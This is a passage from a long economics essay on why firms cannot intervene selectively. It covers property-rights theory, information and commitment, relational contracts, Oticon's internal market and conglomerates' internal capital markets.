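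In this model, bargaining always leads to the best use of the machines, given what each side has invested, so an outsider would find no fault with the merged firm's decisions. The harm happens earlier, when the manager stays at home in the evenings instead of putting in extra work, because he knows his bargaining position will be weak. The owner could not fix this by improving her judgement. Masten describes a different problem, in which ownership draws managers into pointless meddling.

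Crémer points out that the same reasoning can be used against mergers. Two separate firms could sign a contract to behave in every respect as if they had merged, which would seem to prove that no merger ever brings a benefit. That conclusion is false for the same reason as Williamson's, because each firm would still control its own assets wherever the contract didn't specify what to do, and would use them for its own benefit.

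### Who owns the customers

Grossman and Hart apply their theory to insurance, where the important asset is the list of policyholders. Some insurers own the list, so an agent who leaves cannot take his clients with him. Other insurers sell through independent agents who own their lists and can move a client to a rival.

An agent who handles a claim well makes the client more likely to renew for years afterwards. The insurer can't verify this care, so it pays a low commission on the first sale and higher ones on renewals. But if the insurer later raises its prices or cuts its service in a region, clients leave and the agent loses the commissions he worked for. An agent who owns the client list can move his clients to another company. This protects him but exposes the insurer, since he can also move them just to earn more.

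Agents should therefore own their client lists where renewals depend heavily on their work, and the figures are consistent with this. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, which covers things like cars and houses, but only about 12% in life insurance, where customers seldom switch whatever the agent does. In one survey, 46% of agents said they frequently placed life insurance policies that run for a few years with companies that let the agent keep the client, while 19% said the same of policies that last a lifetime.

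Another explanation might fit some of these figures. The economist Howard Marvel argued that insurers who advertise heavily need exclusive agents, because an independent agent could pass customers attracted by the advertising to a cheaper rival. Grossman and Hart reply that this doesn't explain the gap between life insurance and other kinds, though they accept that a modified version could supplement their own account. The insurance case is useful but narrow, since it concerns one asset and neither side considers buying the other. In *Vertical Integration*, a survey of the field, Riordan (2007) says that the theory's predictions depend sensitively on which investments managers can make, and that economists find them hard to test.

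The theory also rests on assumptions that Grossman and Hart call very strong. They assume that no contract can cover the managers' investments, the later decisions about production, or the benefits each manager receives. If a contract could fully cover any one of the three, ownership would make no difference. In real firms some of the benefits show up in profits, which a contract can mention. Grossman and Hart are confident that a version of their results would still hold, but they have not proved it. They also concede that ownership may hardly matter when the valuable asset is a person. A client who buys a one-lawyer firm may be no better able to get special service from the lawyer than before. Milgrom and Roberts complain that Williamson cannot explain why law firms stop growing, and their complaint seems to apply to this theory too.

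### Who sees the books

Grossman and Hart assume that a merger reveals nothing new. They say an owner can audit her subsidiary, but a customer could have arranged the same audit of an independent supplier. Michael Riordan disagreed in a 1990 paper, arguing that control of a firm's internal management systems, including its accounts, makes two businesses one firm.

Crémer uses two of Riordan's examples to show how much Grossman and Hart's definition of integration differs from Riordan's. In the first, a company buys raw materials, pays to use another firm's workers and machines, and runs the process itself. Grossman and Hart would call these two separate firms, because the other firm still owns its machines, while Riordan would call the arrangement integrated. In the second, a company leases a specialised machine to a supplier and buys what the supplier makes with it. Grossman and Hart would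 call this arrangement integrated, because the company owns the machine, while Riordan would call the two firms separate.

Control of a supplier's accounts has the benefit of letting the buyer see its costs. Suppose a part is worth 100 to the buyer and costs an independent supplier 90 to make. She can't see his costs, suspects they are nearer 60, and offers 75. He refuses, and they lose the 10 they would have gained from the trade. If she owned his firm, she could see in the accounts that the part costs 90 and order it. In his 2007 survey, Riordan describes this kind of imperfect information as a root of bargaining costs, which a merger reduces.

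But the same access weakens the manager's incentive. If an independent supplier works hard and cuts his costs from 90 to 40, his customer may keep paying the old price because she does not know his costs have fallen. An owner can see the saving and take it for herself. She can also alter the accounts, as Williamson had argued. According to Crémer, the owner in Riordan's simple model alters them whenever she owes the manager anything. Her promise to reward exceptional results is then worthless, and the manager expects this from the start.

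That assumption is crude, since many firms do pay the bonuses they promise. The theory also doesn't explain why a merger should change who knows what, as Riordan acknowledges in his survey. Grossman and Hart suggest in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right itself, in which case it belongs to whoever owns the assets, as does the decision about a second print run. Riordan similarly proposes treating business information as an asset that its owner controls. Under either suggestion the two theories are compatible, and the same manager could face both problems at once.

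An owner can also learn from results without inspecting the books. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a principal who sets the agent's terms for one period, observes how he performs, and then sets new terms for the next. Only the agent knows his own ability. If he does very well in the first period, she learns that he can manage with less generous terms, so an able agent has a reason to hide his ability by performing less well.

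### An owner who means well and knows too much

In these accounts the owner wants more of the money for herself. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows why even a fair-minded owner might not solve the puzzle. Easier access to information about an agent's performance can make it harder for the principal to commit to her threats, which weakens the agent's incentives.

In the model, as he later summarised it, a good result can come from ability or from effort. A manager whose owner sees only results will work hard, partly to convince her that he is able. If she can observe his ability directly, she will know he is able even when his results are bad, so he has less reason to work hard.

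This simplified example uses numbers that do not come from the paper. A good manager values keeping his job at 100. Without special effort, he has a 50% chance of a good result. Special effort raises the chance to 90%, but he counts the effort as a loss of 30.

| What the owner can see | When she dismisses him | Chance of keeping the job without effort | Chance with effort | Value of effort to him | Cost of effort |
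|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | After a bad result | 50% | 90% | 40 | 30 |
| Results and his ability | Never | 100% | 100% | 0 | 30 |

If she sees only results, he makes the effort and comes out 10 ahead. If she can see that he is good, he does not make the effort, and the chance of a good result falls from 90% to 50%.

Her threat in the first case is believable because she will want to carry it out. Suppose half of all candidates are good, and a poor manager gets a good result only 10% of the time. If good managers make the effort, nine out of ten managers with bad results are poor ones, while a replacement has an even chance of being good, so she benefits from dismissing anyone who fails. In the second case she already knows that her manager is good, so dismissing him would mean replacing him with someone who may be poor. He therefore has no reason to believe her if she threatens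 to dismiss him after a bad result.

She can cause this trouble even with imperfect information. The value of effort to him falls in proportion to the chance that she will have learned his ability by the time the results come in. Once that chance exceeds one in four, effort is worth less than 30 to him and he stops making it.

Keeping a manager after a bad result hurts nobody at the time, since he is glad to keep his job and the owner is right to let him. Crémer notes that the two sides can later revise their contract only in ways that do not harm the agent. Williamson had observed that second chances weaken effort, and Crémer's model explains why an owner cannot just decide to be stricter. An arm's-length customer sees only the parts that arrive, so her threat to drop a supplier after a bad batch works, even though she will sometimes be unfair.

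The information also helps the owner. An owner who sees only results will dismiss a good manager one time in ten because he was unlucky, and will keep a poor one just as often because he was lucky. If poor managers do great damage, she may prefer to have the information and accept less effort. She could also pay a bonus for good results. In the illustration, a bonus of 75 would be just enough to compensate the manager for his effort, but an owner who sees only results gets that effort without a bonus. The manager would also have to trust her to pay it.

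Threats other than dismissal also work this way. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, finds that limiting the information that reaches the principal can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows, so keeping the principal at a distance can do more than encourage hard work.

Good intentions can also do harm when a state-owned firm competes with a few private ones, according to a 1990 paper by Helmuth Cremer, Maurice Marchand and Jacques-François Thisse, which Crémer cites. If the state firm cannot commit in advance to how much it will produce, the public can be worse off than with private firms alone, even if the state firm aims at the public good.

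### A dispute that no court will hear

Independent firms can go to court to enforce their promises to each other. A customer can sue a supplier for delivering faulty parts, but if one division of a firm delivers faulty parts to another, courts will mostly decline to hear the dispute, and the divisions have to take it to head office. Williamson calls this legal regime forbearance, and describes the firm as its own final court of appeal. A manager can still sue for unpaid wages, but courts will usually refuse to decide whether his division's transfer price was fair.

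Firms don't often sue each other. Williamson follows the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who wrote in 1931 that a contract gives only a rough framework for how two parties actually deal with each other. But the possibility of a lawsuit still limits what either side can threaten. A division manager has no such protection, because the person he would complain about, or that person's boss, would decide the dispute.

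An owner could not simply let courts hear disputes inside the firm, because their refusal to do so, which Williamson calls forbearance, is part of what she gains by merging. Her orders take effect at once because nobody can appeal against them. If the manager could challenge each change of plan before a judge, the two divisions would have to negotiate like separate firms again. Williamson therefore treats the features of each arrangement as a package. Markets combine strong incentives and enforceable contracts with little central command, while firms combine strong command with weak incentives and forbearance. Selective intervention would require combining the market's incentives with the firm's command.

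A judge who did agree to hear such a case would struggle to decide it. Williamson's Nobel lecture lists four promises that selective intervention requires. In two of them, the owner promises to intervene only when she expects a net gain, and to report that gain honestly and divide it as agreed. In the worked example, coordination brings in 10. If she and the manager had agreed to share it equally, she could report a gain of 4 and hand over 2 instead of 5. To catch her, a judge would have to know what the division would have earned without her intervention. Williamson says the promises would hold only if the owner, the manager and a costless arbiter all knew the facts, and he complains that economists often assume it is enough for the two parties to know them.

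### Separate firms have distant owners too

Baldenius, in *Ownership, incentives, and the hold-up problem*, objects that this comparison is too favorable to independent firms, because their owners seldom manage them. Shareholders and boards can interfere with a salaried chief executive much as head office interferes with a division, so both arrangements may suffer from similar broken promises.

He offers another explanation for weak incentives inside firms, which assumes that owners keep every promise. Two managers bargain over a part by submitting sealed bids, and neither knows the other's costs or benefits. If the part costs 40 to make and is worth 50 to the buyer, the seller might ask for 48 while the buyer offers 44, so the trade fails. Each manager also enjoys running a larger operation, which he gets only if the trade goes through. A manager with a weaker bonus cares less about the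 price and more about completing the trade, so he bids less aggressively. Shareholders of separate firms give their managers strong bonuses to make them bargain hard, so both firms lose trades. A single owner of both units weakens the bonuses, and more trades succeed.

This may well explain some of the salaries in large firms, but it makes Williamson's puzzle harder. The merged firm in Baldenius's model earns more than the two separate firms, so the model gives no reason for firms to stop merging. Crémer's claim is about answers to the puzzle that give such a reason, so this objection does not refute it.

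### Which answers depend on a selfish owner

Crémer's claim fits less well with part of Williamson's own explanation. As Foss pointed out, a manager who no longer owns his machines may wear them out even if the owner never makes another decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom's manager similarly neglects maintenance because his bonus rewards only output. Crémer does not discuss these cases. He might reply that an owner who gave up every later decision about the machines, including whether to take them back, would in effect have given them to the manager. But that would undo the merger, and until then the manager's actions cause the harm.

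The answers therefore imply different remedies. In the table, an unselfish owner is one who cares about the total for both sides, not her own share.

| Source of the trouble | Would an unselfish owner cure it? | Would it help if she could bind her later decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager wears out machines he does not own | No | Only if she can also bind herself to inspect |
| The owner squeezes his receipts through the accounts | Mostly | Yes |
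| The owner bargains from a stronger position (Grossman and Hart) | Yes | Yes |
| Employees lobby the person in charge (Milgrom and Roberts) | No | Yes |
| The owner stops inspecting once the manager behaves (Khalil) | No | Yes |
| The owner keeps a good manager whatever his results (Crémer) | No | Yes |

The second and third rows depend on the owner being selfish. In Grossman and Hart's model, an unselfish owner would run the machines in the way that was best for both sides even if the talks failed, so the manager could count on the whole 50 and would make the effort. The squeeze on receipts depends less clearly on selfishness, which is why the table has "mostly". In Horvat's story, the council took back the computer centre's surplus partly because it thought the centre's members should not earn more than everyone else. An owner with a strong sense of fairness might break the same promise.

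In the last three rows, the problem arises even if the owner means well, because she acts later and does what seems best at the time. She listens to a lobbyist because he may know something useful, saves the cost of an inspection that would probably find nothing, and keeps a manager who deserves to stay. Better judgement would not help her, since each decision is already sensible when she makes it.

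Every row depends on managers having their own interests, even the rows where Crémer stresses only the owner's later decisions. His manager dislikes effort and works only to keep a job he values at 100, so he would stop making the effort if the job were safe. A manager who cared only about the total would make the effort even if he knew his job was safe. He would also look after the machines without inspections, and would not mind if the owner moved the savings to another division's accounts.

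## How far firms can restrain their own interference

Owners often delegate decisions to their managers. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, takes this as a sign that Williamson overstated his case. If managers never believed that owners would leave their decisions alone, firms would hardly bother to delegate. Since delegation is common, some owners must be able to restrain themselves at least some of the time.

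### A cost that firms can live with

The later paper *Cognition and Motivation in the Theory of the Firm* (Foss, 2003) narrows the claim, holding that firms can intervene selectively but not without losses. This still solves the puzzle, because losses from broken or doubted promises would stop a firm growing long before it owned the whole economy. But on this view, an owner who makes her promises more believable can run a larger firm.

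Foss also objects that the worn-out machines are a cost of merging rather than of intervening, and that separate firms break promises too. Both objections support the same conclusion. Foss sees a commitment problem inside firms and another between them, and expects the boundary of a firm to depend on which is worse.

Foss predicted more mergers in countries with weak courts. Jung-Chin Shen, a reader of his blog, replied that diversified business groups in developing countries are often more profitable than specialised firms. This fits Foss's prediction, but such groups may also profit from political connections or from having their own source of capital.

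### Keeping a promise because there is a next year

An owner may keep a promise that no court would enforce so that the manager will believe her next one. Economists call this a relational contract, an informal agreement that holds because both sides value their future dealings.

In the worked example, the manager's winter of effort saves 50, and he would not make it for less than 30. Suppose the owner promises him a bonus of 30 once the work is done, and the same opportunity comes up every year. If she pays, she keeps 20. If she refuses, she keeps all 50 that year, but he never believes her again, so she loses 20 in every later year.

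Her choice depends on her discount factor, δ, which is what 1 received next year is worth to her today. The later losses are worth 20δ + 20δ² + 20δ³ and so on, which adds up to 20δ / (1 − δ). She pays if

20δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 30, which means δ ≥ 0.6.

Most owners would pass this test if the relationship were certain to continue, because they value next year's money at far more than 60% of this year's. But δ is lower when the relationship may end. An owner who values next year's money at 90% of this year's, but sees only a 60% chance that she and the manager will still be working together, has a δ of 0.54. This is below 0.6, so she breaks her promise. Managers therefore have reason to worry when the owner is about to sell or the chief executive is close to retirement.

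The test also gets harder as the promise gets larger:

| What the owner has promised | Gain from breaking the promise | Loss in each later year | She pays if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus of 30 | 30 | 20 | 0.60 |
| A bonus of 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| The whole saving of 50 | 50 | 0 | She never pays |
| The whole 50, with his salary cut by 20 | 50 | 20 | 0.71 |
| A bonus of 80 after an exceptional year | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

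The row where the bonus equals the whole saving matters most for the puzzle. This bonus copies the reward the manager had when he owned the firm, but it fails because the owner gains nothing from his effort and so loses nothing by withholding it. She can fix this by cutting his salary by 20, so that she gains from keeping him at work. Jonathan Levin proved a general version of this in 2003. Since fixed pay can divide the gains however the two sides like, the promise holds if the future value of the relationship exceeds what the owner would save by withholding the bonus.

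In the last row, the manager's work has gone far better than anyone expected, and the agreed formula entitles him to a bonus of 80. To an owner with a δ of 0.7, all his future work is worth about 47, so she does not pay the 80, though she would have paid 30. The council in Horvat's story broke its promise to the computer centre in this situation. An owner could cap the bonus at 47, but then the manager has no reason to attempt work that would earn more.

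Whether the owner pays also depends on how long the manager stays angry. An owner with a δ of 0.9 gains 30 by cheating. She loses only 18 if the manager forgives her after a year, but 34 if he stays angry for two, which is enough to make her pay.

Separate firms also rely on relational contracts. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in 2002 that a merger changes how tempted each side is to break a promise. An independent supplier can take his machines to another customer who offers more, but an employee cannot. Some promises are easier to keep inside a firm and others between firms, so repeated dealing does not favour either arrangement in general.

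### Letting a bad project go ahead

A boss can also promise not to interfere with decisions. Foss, drawing on an earlier paper by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, describes a boss who keeps the formal right to approve projects but promises to approve whatever a subordinate proposes. The subordinate then looks harder for ideas because he knows he will get to carry them out. The firm accepts some bad projects but may still benefit overall. The promise becomes hard to keep when the boss can see that a particular project is bad.

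Suppose the subordinate's extra effort is worth 8 a year to the firm, after allowing for the bad projects, and he stops making it for good if his boss overrules him once. With a discount factor δ of 0.7, his trust is worth about 19 to her. So she will let through a project she knows will lose 15, but stop one that would lose 25.

This boss can keep a promise of restraint, but doing so means letting the firm lose 15 that she could have saved. Williamson's argument requires more, because the owner in his third step collects every gain from intervening and still keeps the old incentives. Foss accepts this point in *More on Selective Intervention*, published in Notes from Strategy Scholar, where he writes that good behaviour by headquarters typically means passing up chances to create value.

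The cost would be smaller if the subordinate could see that the project was hopeless, since he might not hold the decision against her, but often he can't. Foss points out that employees have to guess why a boss intervened, and they sometimes guess wrong. They may accept a sweeping loss of freedom if they think a crisis requires it, and resent a small change that was good for everyone. They also come to regard the freedom they have as theirs, so losing some of it hurts more than gaining it pleased them. Foss suggests that lucky and unlucky guesses may help explain why firms in the same industry develop different cultures. A firm whose staff happen to trust its managers can take over more activities than one whose staff do not.

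### Making interference harder

If a boss can't rely on her own patience, the firm can make it harder for her to interfere or give her more to lose if she does. Foss collects several ways of doing this, mostly from theory.

A boss can stake her reputation on staying out of certain decisions by announcing to the whole company that she will. The firm can also require a middle manager to get his superior's permission before overruling anyone. This helps if the middle manager enjoys overruling people and his superior does not, but it gives no protection against interference by the superior.

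More layers of management help in a different way, because less information reaches the top. A chief executive who knows little about a project has little basis for interfering with it, so her promise to leave it alone is more believable, as in Crémer's model of the arm's-length owner. But in the worked example, an owner who knows too little about the supply division to squeeze its receipts probably also knows too little to coordinate its schedule with her own, and so loses the gain of 10 she bought it for.

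Some employees can protect themselves. A manager with rare skills or loyal customers can do great damage by leaving, so his boss hesitates to overrule him. Weaker employees get some of the same protection from trade unions and from rival firms that would like to hire them. Foss adds that financial markets also punish harmful interference, at least roughly, because it lowers profits. The owner doesn't control these restraints, so they are more believable than a promise she could later withdraw.

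A firm can also adopt rules of procedure, such as requiring headquarters to hear a subsidiary's managers and explain its reasons before it overrules them. *The role of procedural justice for global strategy and subsidiary initiatives* (Asmussen, Foss and Nell, 2019) uses game theory to analyse such rules in multinational companies. Headquarters can often make better use of a subsidiary's idea by overruling the people who had it, but it destroys value if those people regard this as meddling. The paper gives only qualified support for procedural rules, which, according to Foss's later summary, can sometimes be counterproductive.

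Google tried a simpler remedy in 2010. *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (Klein 2010) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had created "autonomous units", which could run like independent start-ups with almost no approvals from headquarters. Google would supply services such as legal work, office space and travel, and leave the rest to the units. Insiders doubted that the arrangement would last, and the reporter thought such arrangements usually work briefly before the big company's procedures creep in. Scott Masten, whose reading of Williamson stresses meddling, commented under Klein's post: "This time will be different. We promise." The report is evidence that a large firm took the problem seriously, but it covers only the policy and some people's expectations of it, not the results.

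### The market inside Oticon

Oticon, a Danish hearing aid maker, went much further than Google, and its experience is much better documented. Foss studied how the company built something close to a market inside its headquarters, and why it abandoned most of that system about five years later.

Oticon led the hearing aid industry in 1979 with 15% of the market, but by the end of 1987 its share had fallen to 7%. The company was good at making aids worn behind the ear, and its managers had expected the newer kind, worn inside the ear, to fail. Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988. He began by cutting costs and staff and making nearly every decision himself, even approving trivial expenses. After about a year he concluded that cuts could do no more for the company, and he switched to extreme delegation.

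In April 1990 Kolind gave his employees a six-page memo titled "Think the Unthinkable". On 8 August 1991 the headquarters moved to a new building where nobody had an office. Employees wheeled their papers from desk to desk on trolleys, and shredded paper fell down a glass tube in the lobby to show that the company intended to do without it. The company abolished departments and most job titles. Kolind called the result the "spaghetti organization".

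Any Oticon employee could propose a project to a committee made up of Kolind and the managers for development, marketing and support. The committee required only that a project fit the company's business and show a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30%, and it approved projects readily. The project leader then advertised on an electronic notice board, and colleagues joined as many projects as they liked. At first, employees had to hold at least three jobs, two of them outside their own field. Project leaders competed for staff, negotiated their pay and ran the work as they saw fit. The company linked pay to measured performance and invited employees to buy shares, which more than half of them did. Kolind invested 25 million kroner of his own money, roughly $4 million. Oticon did not set transfer prices, so its internal market was for people's time and product ideas.

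Oticon did very well for several years. Employees revived work on in-the-ear hearing aids that had begun as early as 1979 and then been shelved. Product development time halved, and by 1993 half of Oticon's sales came from products launched in that year or the previous two. Revenue rose from 477 million kroner in 1991 to 1,087 million in 1996, although the overall market was hardly growing. The profit margin rose from 1.8% to 12.8%.

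The committee, however, could still stop a project or change its staff at any time, and it did so very often. It met each project team every three months. It intervened when new technology had made a project pointless, when a project had drifted in an unexpected direction, or when the idea had been poor from the start. These are respectable reasons, and the owner in Williamson's puzzle might well have acted on them. Kolind believed that he and the committee often understood a project's prospects better than the team did, and Foss doubts that they ever intended to hold back.

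Oticon's employees had heard a great deal about freedom and self-organisation, and the interruptions made them increasingly frustrated. At a 1995 meeting that the company announced as "Take shots at top management!", they complained that managers interrupted projects for no apparent reason and that the company was far better at starting projects than at finishing them. Oticon began its retreat the following year.

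| Decision | Under the spaghetti organisation | After the retreat began in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a project | Any employee could propose one | Senior managers start most of them |
| Choosing the project leader | Employees put themselves forward | A central unit appoints the leader |
| Setting pay | Project leaders negotiated it | Project leaders have less say |
| Joining projects | Employees chose freely | The company controls how people divide their time |
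| Changing an approved project | The committee did so often | Managers rarely do so |

Oticon's managers took back many of the decisions they had delegated, yet they interfered less with approved projects. They now had an explicit policy of sticking to the projects they approved, and one reason they gave was that projects were better founded from the start. Oticon seems to have found it easier to keep its promise not to interfere once that promise covered fewer decisions.

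Foss considers several other explanations for the retreat. About 70 projects ran at once, but managers kept records only of the 10 to 20 largest, and nobody added up the hours each person had promised. People signed up for more work than they could do and left when a better project came along, so project leaders could never be sure of finishing. Foss thinks a simple limit on the number of projects per person could have fixed this. Some teams hid what they knew from rival teams, and some lobbied the committee, since high-priority projects attracted staff. The personnel manager regarded the lobbying as a fairly minor problem. Kolind was also spending more of his time on companies that Oticon had bought, and the organisation may have depended on his personal influence. Foss concedes that the smaller problems may together have become serious, but he considers the committee's interference the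 most likely decisive cause.

He may be right, but this is one company that changed many things at once. He relied mainly on other people's descriptions and press articles, along with interviews with Kolind and the personnel manager in June 2000, and he aimed to see how far economic theory could explain the story. The company's accounts are inconclusive. Revenue rose in every year of the experiment and kept rising afterward, reaching 1,884 million kroner in 1999. The profit margin fell from 17.9% in 1994 to 12.4% in 1995, but a single bad year could have many causes.

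Foss thinks Kolind could conceivably have saved the internal market by promising at the outset not to interfere, but doubts that the promise would have lasted. Oticon began with an elaborate system that measured each employee's performance in three to eight ways. The system missed important things, such as whether people shared their knowledge, and the company soon replaced it with simpler, more subjective assessments. The shares were too small a part of most people's income to fill the gap. Since managers could not rely on rewards to keep projects on course, they had to watch the projects closely, and in doing so they would see things they wanted to change.

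### When frequent intervention goes with better results

More recently, Foss has defended headquarters that intervene a great deal. *Functional Strategy Implementation in Multi-Unit Organizations* (2025), which he wrote with Michael Glock, Phillip Nell and Torben Pedersen, examines one large European financial services company whose central functions, such as information technology and human resources, have subunits in different countries. The researchers surveyed 528 subunits from 48 functions in 13 countries at two points in time. They measured what they call the intervention frequency climate, the shared impression among a function's subunits of how often headquarters intervenes in their decisions.

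Subunits carried out the company's strategy better in functions where people saw headquarters intervening often. Foss argues that this is because managers watch how headquarters treats everyone, not only how it treats them. When it intervenes only occasionally, they wonder what has gone wrong and what it wants, but they see constant intervention as normal and as a sign that headquarters cares about the strategy. This directly challenges selective intervention, because it implies that being selective can itself do harm.

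It may also help explain what went wrong at Oticon. The committee there intervened often too, but Kolind had told everyone that teams would run themselves. If broken expectations do more damage than the interventions, a company that never promised much freedom could intervene every week and upset people less, though the survey did not test this.

The survey also cannot show that the interventions caused the better results. WU Vienna's *How can headquarters intervention promote strategy implementation?*, a university news item about an earlier version of the study, describes a "positive impact", while the published abstract reports only an association. Headquarters may pay most attention to the functions whose strategy matters most, and those functions may try harder anyway. Managers who are implementing a strategy well may also notice more of what headquarters does. Asking several people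 in each subunit reduces the risk that one person's mood affects all the answers, and asking at two points in time shows whether the pattern persists, but neither rules out these explanations. Foss reports "significantly higher" implementation, which in statistics means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the difference was necessarily large. Because climate is a property of the whole function, the main comparison is between 48 functions rather than 528 subunits, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

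The choice of outcome matters even more for Williamson's puzzle. The study measures how well subunits carry out a strategy that headquarters has chosen, and close supervision ought to help with that. It does not compare them with independent firms, or measure the ideas and extra effort a manager might have contributed if left alone. The manager in the worked example could score well on such a survey by following his new owner's instructions promptly, even if he spent his winter evenings at home instead of doing extra work.

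## What conglomerates and planned economies show

Conglomerates own several largely unrelated businesses, and researchers can compare these businesses with similar independent firms to try to judge whether they would have done better on their own. A survey of one company cannot show this. Much of the research on conglomerates is about how they allocate capital. An independent firm raises capital from banks and investors, while a division of a conglomerate requests it from headquarters, which collects the cash that all the divisions earn and decides which of them may spend it. Economists call this arrangement an internal capital market.

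### Picking winners

Headquarters can move capital from a weaker division to a stronger one, which a bank can't easily do with its customers. Suppose two businesses can each borrow 100. The first would turn its 100 into 150, and could turn a second 100 into 140. The other would turn its 100 into 110. As separate firms they borrow 100 each and end up with 260. A company that owns both can borrow the same 200, put all of it into the first business and end up with 290. If a bank tried to do this, the manager it turned away could go to another bank. Headquarters can stop a manager from borrowing elsewhere because it owns the assets he would offer as security.

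Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, calls this winner-picking. In his model, headquarters can add value even when it cannot borrow more than its businesses could in total on their own. The extra 30 is the sort of gain that Williamson's owner hoped to get by intervening selectively. Even a chief executive who cares mostly about her own importance has reason to pursue it. She may want a bigger firm than shareholders would like, but once she has all the capital she can get, she presumably wants the firm to be worth as much as possible. Stein's model also implies that winner-picking may work better when headquarters oversees a few related projects, which counts against having one firm own everything.

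Brusco and Panunzi show in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* that a company can lose value even if headquarters always moves capital to its best use. Managers in the paper's model enjoy having money to invest, and work less hard to earn it if headquarters may give it to someone else. Suppose the second business's 100 is cash that its manager earned, not a loan, and that he earns only 60 if he expects to lose it. Headquarters then has 160, puts all of it into the first business and ends up with 234, compared with 260 for the separate firms, though the manager also benefits from working less. Headquarters is still right to move the 60, since the first business makes better use of it. The loss occurs because the manager expects the move, as with the supplier in the worked example.

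### Feeding the weak divisions

Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, argue that money often flows from strong divisions to weak ones. In their model, a division manager can neglect his work to build up his résumé, for example by speaking at industry conventions, so that the chief executive has to offer him more to stay. The manager of a weak division loses less by neglecting it, so he does this more. The manager of a strong division also has less reason to leave, because he already enjoys running a large and well-funded business. The chief executive therefore has to offer something extra to the manager of the weak division.

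If the chief executive gave the weak division's manager cash, no capital would be misallocated. But she is an employee too, and the cash comes out of a budget she could spend on things she likes, or out of profits that affect her bonus. Suppose she enjoys perks and prestige worth 5% of the whole company's output, he enjoys the same share of his own division's output, and he wants something worth 1 to him. She can pay him 1 in cash, or move enough capital to his division to raise its output by 20. If the strong division's output then falls by 30, the company's output falls by 10 overall, at shareholders' expense. She loses only 5% of that, or 0.5, so she moves the capital rather than give up 1 in cash.

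There is a limit to how far she will go. She stops moving capital, at the latest, when

return on the last unit of capital in the strong division ÷ return on it in the weak division = 1 + γ/φ.

Here γ is the manager's share of his division's output and φ is her share of the company's. If both are 5%, the last unit of capital can earn twice as much in the strong division as in the weak one before she stops moving capital to the weak one. If she cared about the company's output as much as its owners do, φ would be 1 and the last unit could earn at most 1.05 times as much in the strong division. Nearly all the waste therefore comes from her weak incentives, although a division manager's lobbying triggers it.

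The waste should be greatest when a company has one very strong division and one very weak one. If both are weak, taking capital from either makes its manager harder to keep, so the chief executive pays both in cash and invests sensibly. In intermediate cases, each manager may lobby only because he expects the other to, even though both would prefer not to. Breaking up the company would end the subsidy, but the weak division's manager would still spend time improving his job prospects elsewhere. Scharfstein and Stein do not model any benefits of common ownership, so they cannot say when a breakup would be worthwhile overall.

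They cite several studies of company accounts that fit their view. Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found that a division's investment depends on the cash flow of unrelated divisions in the same company, whether or not it has the best opportunities. Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales found that diversified companies invested relatively more than independent firms in weak lines of business and relatively less in strong ones. The pattern was strongest in companies whose lines of business differed most in their prospects, and the stock market tended to value those companies at the largest discount.

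*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) compared conglomerates' divisions with independent firms in the same industries. The independent firms' investment responded to how promising their industries looked, but the divisions' investment hardly did. Divisions responded more where top managers owned more of the company's shares, as the formula predicts. By 1994, only 53 of the 165 conglomerates in the sample were still diversified and independent. Another 55 had sold off unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and their investment had come to look more like that of independent firms. Other companies had bought most of the remaining 57.

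Judith Chevalier objected that conglomerates' divisions may differ from independent firms in ways the data do not show. For instance, a company might buy businesses that already invested in unusual ways, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the pattern to the new owner. Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and Scharfstein responded by following the same divisions before and after their parents spun them off. A division's investment responded markedly less to its industry's prospects before the spin-off. This is better evidence, though headquarters chooses which divisions to spin off and may choose the ones it was managing worst.

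Many companies seem to favor their most promising divisions and prop up weak ones at the same time. In *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) surveyed the chief financial officers of 115 diversified companies in Western Europe. They said they frequently moved capital from divisions that earned plenty of cash to ones that earned little but had good opportunities. Many also admitted that they spread capital more evenly than the financial case justified. Their main reason was that people inside and outside the company treat each division's budget as a signal. Presumably the managers of a division that gets nothing will conclude that headquarters has given up on it.

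The same survey found that divisions could spend, on average, about 40% of the capital budget without approval. Headquarters that most distrusted their managers tended to let each division invest only the cash it had earned, which meant giving up winner-picking. These are managers' own accounts of their decisions, and only 115 of the 992 companies that received the questionnaire in 2010 returned it complete. But the even-handedness they reported does not flatter the officers, so they had little reason to invent it.

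### What happens to inventors after a takeover

Seru's *Firm Boundaries Matter* (2014), a study of corporate research, is closer to the worked example, in which the merger reduces effort that nobody can order. Seru asked what happens to a firm's inventions after a conglomerate buys the firm. He suspected that novel research would suffer because outsiders find it hard to judge. Researchers who fear for their budgets can slant what they tell headquarters, and senior managers who know this may prefer not to start novel projects.

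Conglomerates may tend to buy firms that have just had their one big idea and whose research would have declined anyway, so comparing conglomerates with other firms would not settle the matter. Seru instead compared firms whose friendly mergers went through with firms whose friendly mergers failed. He read news reports on each failed merger and kept only those that seemed to have failed for reasons unrelated to research, such as deals around the stock market crash of 1987. If he chose well, it was a matter of chance which firms ended up with a new owner.

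He measured novelty by how often later patent applications cited a firm's patents. Novelty fell by about 60% at the firms that conglomerates bought, relative to the firms whose mergers failed. For example, suppose patents in both groups had been drawing ten citations each. If the unsold firms' patents still draw ten after the merger date and the acquired firms' patents draw four, the merger has reduced novelty by 60%. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any change that would have happened to both.

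Mergers that did not create a more diversified company showed no such fall, so the upheaval of being bought is probably not the cause. The fall was larger when the buyer already moved capital actively among its divisions. Most inventors stayed at the acquired firms, and they left at about the same rate as at the unsold ones, but the impact of an average inventor's work fell by more than half. At Houston Oil and Minerals, by contrast, the explorers had left.

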